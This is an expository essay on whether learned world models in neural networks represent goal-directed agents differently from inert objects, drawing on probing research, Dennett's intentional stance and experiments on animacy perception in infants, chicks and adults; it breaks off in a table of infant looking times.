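# Do learned world models represent other agents differently from inert surroundings?

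## What would count as representing agents differently

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical settings, which training adjusts until the program's outputs improve. Many networks are trained to predict what comes next from the opening frames of a video, the state of a game or the start of a sentence. To predict well, a network has to account both for things moved by outside forces, such as balls, rain and falling cups, and for people, animals and game opponents, who pursue goals and act on beliefs. A network might represent these two kinds of thing differently, or it might predict both without distinguishing them.

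Suppose that a ball and a mouse cross a room side by side towards a piece of cheese. Somebody rolled the ball; the mouse is hungry. As long as both keep to a straight line and a steady speed, one rule predicts them both: each will carry on as before. Put a low wall across the room and the predictions part. The ball will hit the wall and bounce, while the mouse will go round the end. Take the wall away and move the cheese a metre to the left, and the ball rolls on to where the cheese used to be, whereas the mouse turns. Now move the cheese while the mouse is looking elsewhere. The mouse should head for the old spot, so a good forecast needs its belief as well as its goal. (The ball also heads for the old spot, which is one reason why beliefs are harder to test for than goals.)

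The usual way of defining an agent by how one predicts it goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971). His *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works from its material makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

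An agent is a thing whose behaviour an observer predicts well by attributing goals to it, and often beliefs. An inert thing is one whose behaviour the observer predicts well from outside forces or fixed rules alone. The attribution has to improve the prediction. Dennett pointed out that crediting a lectern with a wish to stay where it is adds no predictive power, even though the lectern does stay there. Neither definition depends on life or consciousness, so a chess program is an agent and an anaesthetised mouse sliding down a ramp is inert.

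### Looking inside a network

"World model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics in support of understanding, prediction or decisions. Some researchers, including Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, define a world model as also encoding the behaviours and goals of the agents in the simulated world. That definition describes what a good model should encode, but leaves open whether any given network encodes it. A more neutral definition suits the mouse and the ball better, in which a world model is the part of a network, or a whole network, that holds the state of its surroundings and predicts how that state will change.

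A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. They come in layers, each computed from the one before. Activations carry no labels, so researchers find out what they contain by training a probe, a small classifier or regressor that predicts some variable from them. For example, researchers might run a thousand clips through the network, label each as showing a mouse or a ball, train a probe to tell the two apart from the activations, and test it on new clips. The probe's score is informative only to the extent that it beats the floor, which is the score that simple features of the input would give without the network. *Beyond World Models* (2025) singles out as a landmark a probing experiment in which researchers recovered the state of the board from the activations of a network that had learned to play the board game Othello.

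A network can encode information that doesn't affect its output. Researchers therefore also run causal interventions, in which they change activations or components inside the network and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

### Four claims

"The network represents agents differently" can mean at least four things, each asking for more than the one before:

1. A probe can read from the activations whether a thing is an agent or inert.
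2. The network predicts agents by their goals and inert things by forces.
3. The network's output depends on its internal distinction between agents and inert things.
4. Separate machinery inside the network handles agents.

A probe can distinguish agents from objects in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use goals to predict what agents will do. Suppose a network has seen mice and balls only in empty rooms. A probe can tell them apart almost perfectly because mice have whiskers and fur. But the network predicts motion by extending each thing's last movement, so it predicts that a mouse heading toward a wall will run into it.

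Goal-based prediction also doesn't show that the network uses a general distinction between agents and inert things. A network could predict that the mouse will go round the wall and the ball will bounce by using a separate rule for each kind of thing: mice head for cheese, cats head for mice, balls roll. A probe might still find a direction in the activations that separates agents from inert things. But if an experimenter shifted the mouse's activations along that direction to the value typical of balls, the network would still predict that the mouse will go round the wall, because its rules depend on whether something is a mouse, not on whether it is an agent.

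Suppose instead that the shift works, and the model now predicts that the mouse will bounce. The model may still use the same machinery for mice and balls. One routine could move everything towards an end point, with the label determining only whether that point is set by the cheese, for an agent, or by current momentum, for an inert object. Damaging that routine would spoil both forecasts. To show that the machinery is separate, an experimenter would have to disable some components and spoil only the forecasts for mice, and preferably disable others and spoil only the forecasts for balls.

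Real networks show something close to this last case, though only for inert objects. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examined V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of networks that learn from video by filling in missing parts. The activations that carried a ball's direction of motion were almost unrelated to those that separated physically possible from impossible videos. Yet both abilities relied on the same attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of the input, so finding separate codes is poor evidence that a network uses separate machinery.

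### Criteria for a world model, applied to the mouse

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, put several of these distinctions into a definition. They cut the network in two at some layer. A world W gives rise to the input X through an observation function α. The first half of the network, f₁, turns X into activations Z, and the second half, f₂, turns Z into the output Y. The activations contain a world model M if a simple function g reads M from them and agrees, at least approximately, with a simple description φ₁ of the world itself:

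φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In the mouse example, W is the room, α is the camera, X is the frames so far, and Y is the predicted next frame. M could hold a label, "agent" or "inert", and the object the mouse is heading for. φ₁ is what a person watching the room would report, and g is a linear probe. The definition would be empty if g didn't have to be simple, since a complicated enough g could compute the label and the object itself.

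Li and colleagues add conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input. If every mouse in the clips is grey and every ball red, a linear function of the pixels already separates them, so finding the distinction inside the network would not show that the network learned it. Drawing both as identical dots removes that shortcut. A world model is "emergent" only if no equally simple function can compute it from the output. A network trained to caption clips "animal" or "object" fails this condition because its output is the label. In a next-frame predictor, the mouse's position may also fail, since the predicted frame shows it. The mouse's goal is more likely to pass, because one more frame seldom reveals the destination.

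A world model is causal if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the expected way. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that had learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked the writer's sentiment. The network produced negative text when experimenters fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. A similar experiment on the mouse would change its encoded goal from the cheese to a hole in the skirting board and check whether the model then predicts that the mouse will turn towards the hole. A causal model is causally complete if it determines the whole output. The mouse's goal does not, because the next frame also includes details such as shadows and fur. A causal model may also be only local, holding for mice in rooms but not for people in a crowd. Li and colleagues suspect that researchers will find at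 most local models in general-purpose systems.

Under this definition, high accuracy is not evidence of a world model. A lookup table can predict every board in noughts and crosses, but they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. The definition also covers only the state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to later work. Its criteria therefore address whether the agent label can be read from the model and whether it affects the output. They do not address whether the model uses separate machinery for agents, or whether its forecasts follow goals in new layouts. Testing the latter would require layouts with walls and with the cheese moved.

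### What the world-model theorem leaves open

A theorem might seem to make some of this testing unnecessary. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They define a world model as the transition function, the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent sees the environment's full state.

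The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. Say that a robot can push a sticky door, and that the door opens with probability p. The experimenter sets an either-or goal: push the door a fixed number of times and finish with at most k openings, or with more than k, and show by the first action which of the two it will be. A competent robot picks the likelier option. As k rises from zero the choice flips, and the flip comes close to the point where k, divided by the number of pushes, equals p. For a robot that handles goals of up to n successive steps, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy, the error of the estimate is at most

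√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With n = 101, δ = 0.5 and an even chance of opening, that comes to 0.1. Longer goals require the robot to have a more accurate model, even if it often fails. But Richens and colleagues also proved that one cannot infer anything about the probabilities from the choices of agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the main result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that agents see only in part.

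If the mouse is in the robot's room, the state has to include the positions of the mouse and the cheese, and an accurate transition function will give a high probability to the mouse stepping towards the cheese. On a floor of ten squares by ten, a robot, a mouse and a piece of cheese can stand in a million arrangements. A table with a million rows for each action would be as accurate as a model that gives the mouse a goal, even if nothing in it marked the mouse as an agent. Richens and colleagues note that they proved the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it in any particular way, such as for planning. Their theorem also concerns systems that pursue goals, so it does not apply to a network that only predicts video.

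Dennett imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every movement of every human body without treating anyone as having beliefs or desires. He thought they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares through indefinitely many different movements of fingers and vocal cords, all with much the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what those movements have in common. The accuracy of a trained network's predictions cannot show whether it represents agents as having beliefs and desires, as we do, or only as moving bodies, as the Martians do.

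### Reasons to expect a distinction, and reasons to doubt it

The main reason to expect a network to represent agents differently is that its capacity is limited, and a goal can summarize a lot of behaviour compactly. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) measured how much a goal shortens the description of a path in a small grid world with four coloured balloons. They described each path in two ways. The "device" description treats the moving object as following a table of reactions to its last move and the square in front of it. The agent description treats it as heading for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. The length of a description is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the path, so shorter is better.

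| Path | Cost as device | Cost as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To a balloon by a slow route (66 steps instead of 36) | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| In circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| At random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path, the gap of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. For circling and wall-following, the odds are heavily against one. Similarly, Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which a wish to reach the ground does not. A predictor under pressure to be brief would therefore do well to use goals for some things and not for others. However, the experimenters supplied the four goals, whereas a network that learns from raw video has to discover that goals exist. More fundamentally, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*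 (2025) questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, since one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. A definition based on predictive success can still work if experimenters pick cases where the two descriptions differ as widely in that success as they do for the mouse and the ball.

The reason for doubt is that large networks often predict well without learning a compact general rule. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, even in solar systems new to it. They then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to output the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law should have picked this up easily, but its forces were inaccurate, and the formula that best described them was nonsensical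 and changed from one part of the data to another. When the Othello networks in the same study were adapted to new tasks, they generalised according to the legal next moves rather than the board, although a probe can read the board from such networks. Joseph and colleagues' video networks also lacked the compact, reusable variables of a physics engine. If networks don't use anything like a force to predict even a ball's motion, then "predicts inert things by forces" can only mean that their forecasts change as forces would require. A network that learns gravity as a collection of special cases could also learn mice, cats and people that way.

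Whether a network memorizes arrangements or learns a general rule probably depends on how varied its training data are. In a single room of a hundred squares with no walls, a mouse and its cheese have 10,000 arrangements, which a large network can store. If each square may also hold a wall, there are about 10³⁰ layouts. No network can store that many, but the rule "take the shortest open route to the cheese" covers them all. Even so, the network might apply that rule only to mice. A general category of agents becomes useful only when the training data include many kinds of goal-seeker in many settings. The way to find out whether a network has formed such a category is to test it on layouts and creatures that were left out of its training.

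## Cues to test for: how people and animals pick out agents

Psychologists have long tested people and animals with moving triangles, discs and single dots. These shapes have no animal features, so a viewer who tells agents from inert things must rely on how they move. Most of this work measures animacy, the property of being, or seeming to be, alive or self-moving. Animacy overlaps with agency, but an anaesthetised mouse is alive without acting as an agent, and a chess program can be an agent without being alive.

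### Shapes that seem alive

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 viewers to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as living things, nearly always people, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, who hides in the house. The remaining viewer described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, though she once called the large triangle "he".

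Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people. All but one of them used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle. Heider and Simmel traced such judgments to the geometry. Shapes that enter and leave together seem to belong together, and the one that hits more often and drives the other back seems stronger. A third group of 44 saw the film in reverse. All but two again described human actions, though their stories varied much more. The questions asked this group what kind of person each shape was, which weakens that result.

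The film mixes many cues, so it can't show which of them matter. It is also only one film, and many researchers had kept using it, so psychologists made 32 new ones for *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*.

In *Perception of Animacy from the Motion of a Single Object* (2000), Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman showed viewers a single dot that changed speed and direction once. The larger the changes, the more alive the dot seemed. *Motion context and animacy* reports a replication that added a stationary rectangle to the scene. When the dot just reached the rectangle as its velocity changed, viewers mostly stopped seeing the change as intentional. The same change in motion can therefore look alive or inert, depending on whether an external cause is visible.

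*The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality* (Tremoulet and Feldman, 2006) found that surroundings can either strengthen or suppress the impression that a dot is alive, and that this impression is stronger when viewers attribute more intention to the dot. Tremoulet and Feldman concluded that seeing something as alive may require attributing some minimal mental capacity to it. The ratings fit that view, but they would look the same if one cue separately produced the impressions of life and intention.

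Chasing gives a more objective measure, because there is a right answer. In *The Psychophysics of Chasing* (2009), Gao, Newman and Scholl had people look for a "wolf" disc pursuing a "sheep" disc among other moving discs. They varied how far the wolf's heading could stray from the straight line to the sheep. People spotted direct pursuit easily, but their performance fell steeply as the permitted angle grew. A wider angle slows the wolf's approach only slightly. If its heading varies evenly within θ on either side of the line, it approaches a distant, stationary sheep at an average of sin θ/θ times its full speed (with θ in radians), which is still 83% at 60 degrees. People evidently respond more to how directly the wolf heads for the sheep than to how well it closes the distance.

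Detecting a chase also depends on more than the wolf's path. In *What are the underlying units of perceived animacy*, van Buren, Gao and Scholl (2016) kept the wolf's and sheep's motion the same but joined each by a thin line to a different distractor. Viewers then found the chase harder to spot, apparently because the visual system detects chasing between whole objects, and the lines made the wolf and sheep parts of larger objects.

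Biological motion, the pattern in which a body's parts move together, is a different kind of cue. In the 1970s the psychologist Gunnar Johansson showed that people can see someone walking from just a few points of light on the walker's joints, even though any single still frame looks like scattered dots.

### Chicks, newborns and other primates

Chicks can help show whether these cues need learning because, as *When shapes are more than shapes* points out, they can stay in complete darkness from hatching until the test. Human reactions don't settle the question, since adults have spent years watching animals and nobody can deprive babies of early experience.

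In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) tested 765 such chicks, with 95 or 100 in each comparison. Each chick spent six minutes in a runway with a different display of 13 moving dots at each end. The chicks preferred dots moving like a walking hen to the same dots rotating as a rigid body, and to dots moving at random. But they didn't prefer the hen to a walking cat, or to a scrambled hen in which every dot kept its own movement but was in the wrong place. So the chicks were not recognising a hen, or perhaps any animal. The researchers suggest that chicks respond to semi-rigid motion, in which some points keep their distance from each other while others don't.

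*Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks* (Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara, 2010) describes an experiment that used imprinting, in which a chick becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees soon after hatching. The chicks watched an oval A move up to an oval B and stop, and B then moved off. To human adults, A seems to move by itself and B seems to be pushed. After watching for about 90 minutes, each chick chose between A and B in a runway. The figures below come from Mascalzoni's doctoral thesis, *Origins of Sensitivity to Physical Causality and Animacy*, which also describes three control experiments.

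| What the chicks had watched | Chicks | Time near the oval that moved first |
|---|---|---|
| A hits B, and B moves off at once | 102 | 60.7% |
| B moves, then A, with no contact | 137 | 45.0% |
| A touches B, and B moves off three seconds later | 123 | 51.0% |
| A hits B, but screens hide the start and end of the sequence | 75 | 45.8% |

Only the 60.7% differs significantly from an even split. The controls make it unlikely that the chicks just preferred whichever oval moved first, touched the other or caused it to move. An attraction to any sudden start can't explain the result either, because B also starts from rest in the original sequence. However, the preference is modest, at about a third of a standard deviation, and excludes the 58 of 160 chicks tested with this sequence that never chose. The result also shows only what chicks approach. A filter could steer them towards self-starting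 things without giving them any expectations about what those things will do next.

In other experiments, chicks preferred objects that visibly changed speed (Rosa Salva, Lorenzi and Vallortigara, 2016, *Spontaneous preference for visual cues of animacy in naïve domestic chicks*) and objects that moved upwards (*A spontaneous gravity prior*). They showed no preference for objects that kept a stable body orientation (Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues, 2023, *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*).

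The evidence from human newborns points the same way, but there is less of it. Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues (2016), in *Visual cues of motion that trigger animacy perception at birth*, compared a disc that starts from rest with one that comes out from behind a screen already moving. In Lunghi's thesis, 12 babies averaging 40 hours old looked at the self-starting disc for 41.6 seconds and at the other for 33.8 (d = 0.68, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Ten of the 12 looked longer at the self-starter. Another 12 newborns showed no preference between a disc that turned round by itself and one that turned on touching a screen. They could probably tell the two apart, since 13 other newborns, after growing used to one of these events, spent 58% of their looking time on the new one.

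*Newborns' sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception* (Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on a total of 48 newborns. The babies preferred a disc that sped up and then slowed down to one that moved steadily (d = 0.66, 13 babies). They showed no preference for a disc that only sped up, only slowed down, or slowed down and then sped up. With four tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%, so this result needs a larger replication. The matching preference in chicks makes it more believable.

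Surprise tests compare the reaction to an expected event with the reaction to an unexpected one, measured by looking time in infants and by prediction error in networks. Mascalzoni describes one in which Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009) showed infants of five to six and a half months identical objects, some self-propelled and some inert. The infants were surprised when the inert object reversed direction, stayed put when hit or hung in mid-air, but not when the self-propelled one did. They were surprised when either kind broke a rule that holds for all bodies, such as continuing to exist. Infants therefore seem to relax some physical expectations for self-propelled objects and keep others, which is close to what a good predictor should do.

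*Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* lists several studies in which simple self-started movement was neither sufficient nor necessary for infants to treat an object as goal-directed, so experiments on infants' understanding of goals need separate designs. Adult monkeys also seem to use more than self-propulsion to pick out agents. In a 1998 study by Marc Hauser, cotton-top tamarins saw an object placed in one of two connected chambers and then found it in the other. They were surprised if it was a self-propelled object that wasn't alive, but not if it was a live animal.

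Chimpanzees go further and take account of what a rival can see. In *Chimpanzees Know What Conspecifics Do and Do Not See* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues let a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, while a barrier hid the other from the dominant. Subordinates went for the hidden piece more often. The preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent, so they weren't just drawn to food beside a barrier. The experimenters also gave some subordinates a head start, so they had to choose before the dominant's movements could guide them. Sceptics reply that a chimpanzee could learn to avoid food that has been in a dominant's line of sight, without any concept of seeing. It is hard to design a single experiment that excludes every such rule, and this will also be true for networks.

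### Separate machinery in the brain

An engineer can test whether a network has separate machinery for two abilities by disabling parts of it. In people, strokes and disease sometimes damage parts of the brain, and neurologists look for a dissociation, in which one ability fails while a comparable one survives.

*Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain* (1998), by Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton, describes E.W., a woman who had trouble naming animals and judging facts about them after a stroke, but did much better with artefacts, fruit and vegetables. She was poor at both visual and non-visual facts about animals, and good at visual facts about artefacts. These results conflict with an older theory that the brain sorts knowledge by type of information, and that patients lose animals because people know animals mainly by how they look. On that theory, E.W. should have had more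 trouble with visual facts than with others, including visual facts about artefacts. Caramazza and Shelton concluded that evolution has equipped the brain with distinct systems for animals and for plants.

The main alternative explanation is that animals resemble one another more than tools do, in shape and in other features, so damage to a single system shared by both would make animals hard to tell apart first. This explanation has difficulty accounting for patients with the opposite pattern, who lose knowledge of artefacts but keep knowledge of animals. But E.W.'s case concerns knowledge of a familiar category, so it doesn't show whether she would have seen a triangle chasing a disc as an agent.

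Harris and Fiske (2012), in *The Brooms in Fantasia*, bring together brain imaging studies in which the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, responded to point-light walkers and to shapes that moved as if with intentions. These displays differ from their controls in how things move as well as in whether they seem alive, so the region might respond to certain kinds of complex motion. *Perceiving animacy purely from visual motion cues involves intraparietal sulcus* (2019) used a single dot, which reduces that problem, and reports the involvement of a different region, higher up and further back. It seems doubtful that a single brain region handles animacy for every kind of display.

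The best-known contrast for beliefs is verbal, and compares a false-belief task with a false-photograph control. A false-belief task asks someone to predict what a person will do based on a belief that is no longer true. For example, Anna leaves her keys on the table, her brother puts them in a drawer while she is away, and the participant predicts where she will look for them. Passing the task takes theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states and to predict behaviour from them. It also takes memory and the ability to set aside where the keys really are. The false-photograph control keeps these last two demands but doesn't require reasoning about anyone's mental state. Somebody photographs the keys on the table, moves them to the drawer, and asks where they are in the picture.

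In *People Thinking about Thinking People* (2003), Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher scanned adults as they read stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. The temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responded much more to the belief stories. It responded little to descriptions of people's appearance, which suggests that the mere presence of a person was not the trigger. Jason Mitchell (2008) then found that what looked like the same region on the right side also responds when people have to shift their attention to an unexpected place, and a false-belief story may require a similar shift. The photograph control is also flawed, because an old photograph is a true record of the past, whereas a false belief is wrong about the present. An out-of-date signpost would be a closer match. Researchers have since adapted the photograph control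 for language models.

In 2004 Andrea Heberlein and Ralph Adolphs showed the Heider-Simmel film to S.M., a patient in whom disease had destroyed nearly all of the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, on both sides of the brain. She described the film almost entirely as moving shapes. When they asked questions that treated the shapes as people with personalities, she answered in the same terms. She also described a dog normally. S.M. could evidently think of the shapes as agents but didn't do so unprompted.

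It is less clear how much of this is due to the amygdala. *Anthropomorphizing without Social Cues Requires the Basolateral Amygdala*, by Waytz, Cacioppo and colleagues, tested three women with damage to only part of it. In a pilot study with 14 healthy people for comparison, all three described animated triangles normally. In the main study, they attributed human qualities to lifeless things less than healthy people did, but attributed them to animals and other living things just as much. An amnesic patient in *Social cognition in a case of amnesia with neurodevelopmental mechanisms* also described the film without using animate nouns or mentioning inner states, so the symptom isn't specific to people with amygdala damage. His scores on standard theory-of-mind tests were nonetheless normal or only mildly impaired.

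S.M.'s case is still a useful warning for anyone testing a language model. The model may answer sensibly when asked what the triangle wants, but not use wants when it is just predicting what comes next.

### Do people see too many agents?

Many writers on religion and evolution hold that people over-detect agents, meaning that they see them where there are none. The usual argument is that mistaking a rustle in the grass for a leopard costs little, and the opposite mistake may cost a life. If p is the probability that the noise is a leopard, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alarm, it pays to run whenever

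p > F / (F + M).

If M is 99 times F, the threshold is 1%, and nearly all alarms raised at that probability will be false. The argument is sound, but it applies only to the decision to run. An animal could run when the probability of a leopard is 1% and still estimate that probability accurately.

Direct evidence that people are biased towards seeing agents is mixed. Waytz and colleagues set out the case for treating anthropomorphism as a default, since children reason about animals by analogy with humans and adults apply social rules to computers. They also set out the case that it needs a trigger, such as a human-like face or movement, or the viewer's own wish for company. Heider and Simmel's film is often cited as evidence of over-detection, but it is weaker support than it seems, because viewers saw a fight that its makers had deliberately staged. When triangles merely drift and bounce,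 healthy viewers tend to describe drifting and bouncing. If over-detection evolved as a defence against predators, threat should increase it, but *The Boundary Conditions of the Hypersensitive Agency Detection Device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) found little sign of this in people exposed to threat. People certainly do sometimes see agents that aren't there, some more often than others, but the evidence for a general bias in human perception is much weaker.

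Animals may over-detect agents because missing a leopard is worse than a false alarm. Training on prediction error doesn't penalize missed agents more than false alarms, so this argument gives no reason to expect over-detection in a network. A model trained on human writing might still learn to over-detect agents, since people write about objects such as laptops as if they had intentions. Testers should report hits and false alarms separately, because a network that labels everything an agent would detect every real one.

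### From cues to tests

Each test below needs a floor, based on simple features such as speed and distance.

| Cue | Test on a network | Confound to control |
|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | Play new films of shapes that fight, hide or help, and train a probe to read each shape's role | Memory of the 1944 film or descriptions of it; prompts that call the shapes people |
| Self-propelled start | Show a disc that starts alone or after a hit, then make it reverse in empty space; prediction error should rise more for the disc that needed a hit | Order of movement, contact and total motion; use the delayed and reordered sequences from the chick experiments |
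| Change of speed or direction | Keep a dot's path fixed and put a rectangle at the turning point or off to one side; compare activations and forecasts after the turn | The rectangle itself, which should be on screen both times |
| Chasing | Widen the wolf's angle of pursuit in steps, then make the sheep turn and check whether the forecast for the wolf turns too | Closeness and similar headings; include a disc that follows the sheep's path by coincidence |
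| Biological motion | Compare a point-light walker with scrambled, rigid and random dots | Speed of individual dots; recognition of a familiar body outline |
| What another can see | Put food behind an opaque or a transparent barrier and compare the moves forecast for a rival | Attraction to barriers; learned rules about a rival's line of sight |
| Belief | Match each story about an outdated belief with one about an outdated photograph or signpost | Wording, length and the need to ignore the present state of things |
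| Over-detection | Show drifting and bouncing shapes and count how often the network treats them as agents | The proportion of agents in the training and test data |
| Separate machinery | Disable components and compare the damage to forecasts for agents and for inert things | Difficulty; match the two kinds of forecast for accuracy beforehand |

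## Telling goals from habits: infant experiments and their mathematics

A baby could respond to every cue that something is an agent without expecting it to do anything in particular. To find out whether babies expect agents to pursue goals, psychologists design events in which an agent would next move differently if it were pursuing a goal than if it were repeating a habit. These surprise tests usually begin with habituation, which means repeating one event until the baby looks at it much less. The baby then sees two altered versions of the event.

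### Swapping the toys

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward had nine-month-olds watch an actor reach for one of two toys set side by side. Once the babies had habituated, she swapped the toys' positions. The actor then either took a new path to the same toy or followed the old path, which now led to the other toy. The babies looked longer at the reach for the other toy.

Suppose the toys were a bear on the left and a ball on the right. While the bear stays put, "she wants the bear" and "her arm goes left" predict the same reaches, however many the baby sees. After the swap, a goal predicts a reach to the right for the bear, while a habit predicts another reach to the left, where the ball now is. The babies looked longer when the arm went left as before. If they had been reacting only to unfamiliar movements, they should have looked longer when it went right.

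Woodward ran the same test with inanimate objects. Nine-month-olds didn't show the pattern when an object about the size of the actor's arm touched the toy. Six-month-olds showed it for a human hand but not for an object with digits that closed around the toy, so a grasping movement alone wasn't enough. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern for a person.

In a later replication, *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, 24 infants looked for an average of 9.57 seconds when an agent took the old path to a new goal, and 7.30 seconds when it took a new path to the old goal. Nineteen of them looked longer at the new goal. Their looking had already fallen from 13.81 to 9.40 seconds during familiarization, so the new goal kept their interest from falling further but did not revive it. Predictive gaze, which is where a baby looks while the action is still under way, did not follow the same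 pattern as looking time, so the babies may have found the new goal odd once the agent had reached it without having predicted the old one.

Guajardo and Woodward found in *Is Agency Skin Deep?* that putting a glove on the hand abolished the effect at both seven and twelve months. Woodward's inanimate objects may therefore have failed to produce the effect because they looked unfamiliar, not because the babies took them to be inert. Three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up unaided, look equally long at both events even when the hand is bare. They may still see a goal, because a person can want to touch a certain spot as well as a certain toy, and the swap test classes a wish to touch the spot as a habit. Woo (2023) argues in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that infants can work out what a reach is for before they have any experience of reaching.

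Some inert things also pass the swap test. An iron filing follows a magnet wherever someone moves it, much as a hand follows a toy bear. But if a wall is in the way, the filing presses against it, whereas a hand reaches around it.

### Taking the wall away

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) tested whether infants expect this flexibility. Their 12-month-olds repeatedly watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier and touched a large circle. The barrier was then removed. In one test event the small circle moved straight to the large one, and in the other it made its usual jump. The babies looked longer at the jump, even though it was the movement they had already seen. A control group that had first watched the same jump without a barrier looked equally long at both events, so a general preference for jumps doesn't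 explain the first group's result.

In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) report the same expectation in nine-month-olds; results at six months vary between studies. They explain it by a "principle of rational action", which says that a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the circumstances. Jumping over a barrier meets this condition, but the control group saw the circle jump with nothing in its way, so on this account they had no reason to attribute a goal to it.

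Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accepted the data but objected that if infants had to judge a thing rational before giving it a goal, they could never see an irrational agent. Nobody knew whether infants would deny a goal to a ball that strayed from the shortest path by jumping higher than it needed to or turning two somersaults on the way over. They thought that infants expect only motor competence, the ability to adjust a movement when circumstances change. They proposed a simpler test, in which a black ball keeps heading for a red ball, the experimenter moves the red ball, and the black ball either adjusts or keeps to its old course. Their unpublished data suggested that 11-month-olds expect it to adjust.

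Much of this dispute is about whether infants attribute beliefs, and the jumping-circle experiment can't settle that. Gergely and colleagues first described the result in Dennett's terms, as infants taking the intentional stance. Csibra and Gergely later argued that infants can interpret the action without attributing any mental states. An infant needs to represent only the barrier, the large circle and the physical constraints, all as the infant itself sees them. One can say that the small circle jumped the barrier to reach the large circle without saying that it wanted to be there. Such explanations work as long as the agent's beliefs are true, but fail when the agent acts on a false belief or pretends. A network could also pass the barrier test without representing mental states.

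The barrier may also explain why babies attribute goals to circles but not to gloved hands. A detour round an obstacle is evidence of a goal because few other things would produce it, whereas a straight reach through empty space could have almost any cause. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* combined the two designs to examine this. An agent repeatedly went round a wall to reach the only object on the screen. The experimenters then moved that object and added a second one. They predicted that babies would expect the agent to stay with the first object, even though the agent had never had a choice. They predicted no such expectation in the control group, where the agent followed the same curved path with no wall. The experimenters concluded that infants can attribute a goal without evidence of a preference.

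### What a goal is worth

When an agent chooses two goals equally often, how much effort it will make for each may show which it wants more. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed babies an animated character that approached two other characters equally often. To reach the first, it jumped a low barrier but turned back at a medium one. To reach the second, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back at a high one. At test, the character stood between the two on level ground and went to one of them. The babies looked longer when it went to the first.

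The reasoning they seem to have followed is short. Liu and colleagues write the utility U of an action as the reward R of its goal minus the cost C of getting there:

U = R − C.

If the character acts only when U is above zero, each jump shows that a reward is greater than some cost, and each refusal shows that it is smaller. Write R₁ for the value of the first target and R₂ for that of the second. Then

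C(low) < R₁ < C(medium) < R₂ < C(high),

so the second target is worth more. A real observer can't be so certain, because agents make mistakes, and Liu and colleagues' full model gives probabilities for the rewards instead of strict limits.

They ran the experiment three times, with a different kind of cost each time.

| What made the action costly | Infants | Looking time, lower-valued choice | Looking time, higher-valued choice |
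|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a barrier | 24 | 28.41 s | 21.79 s |
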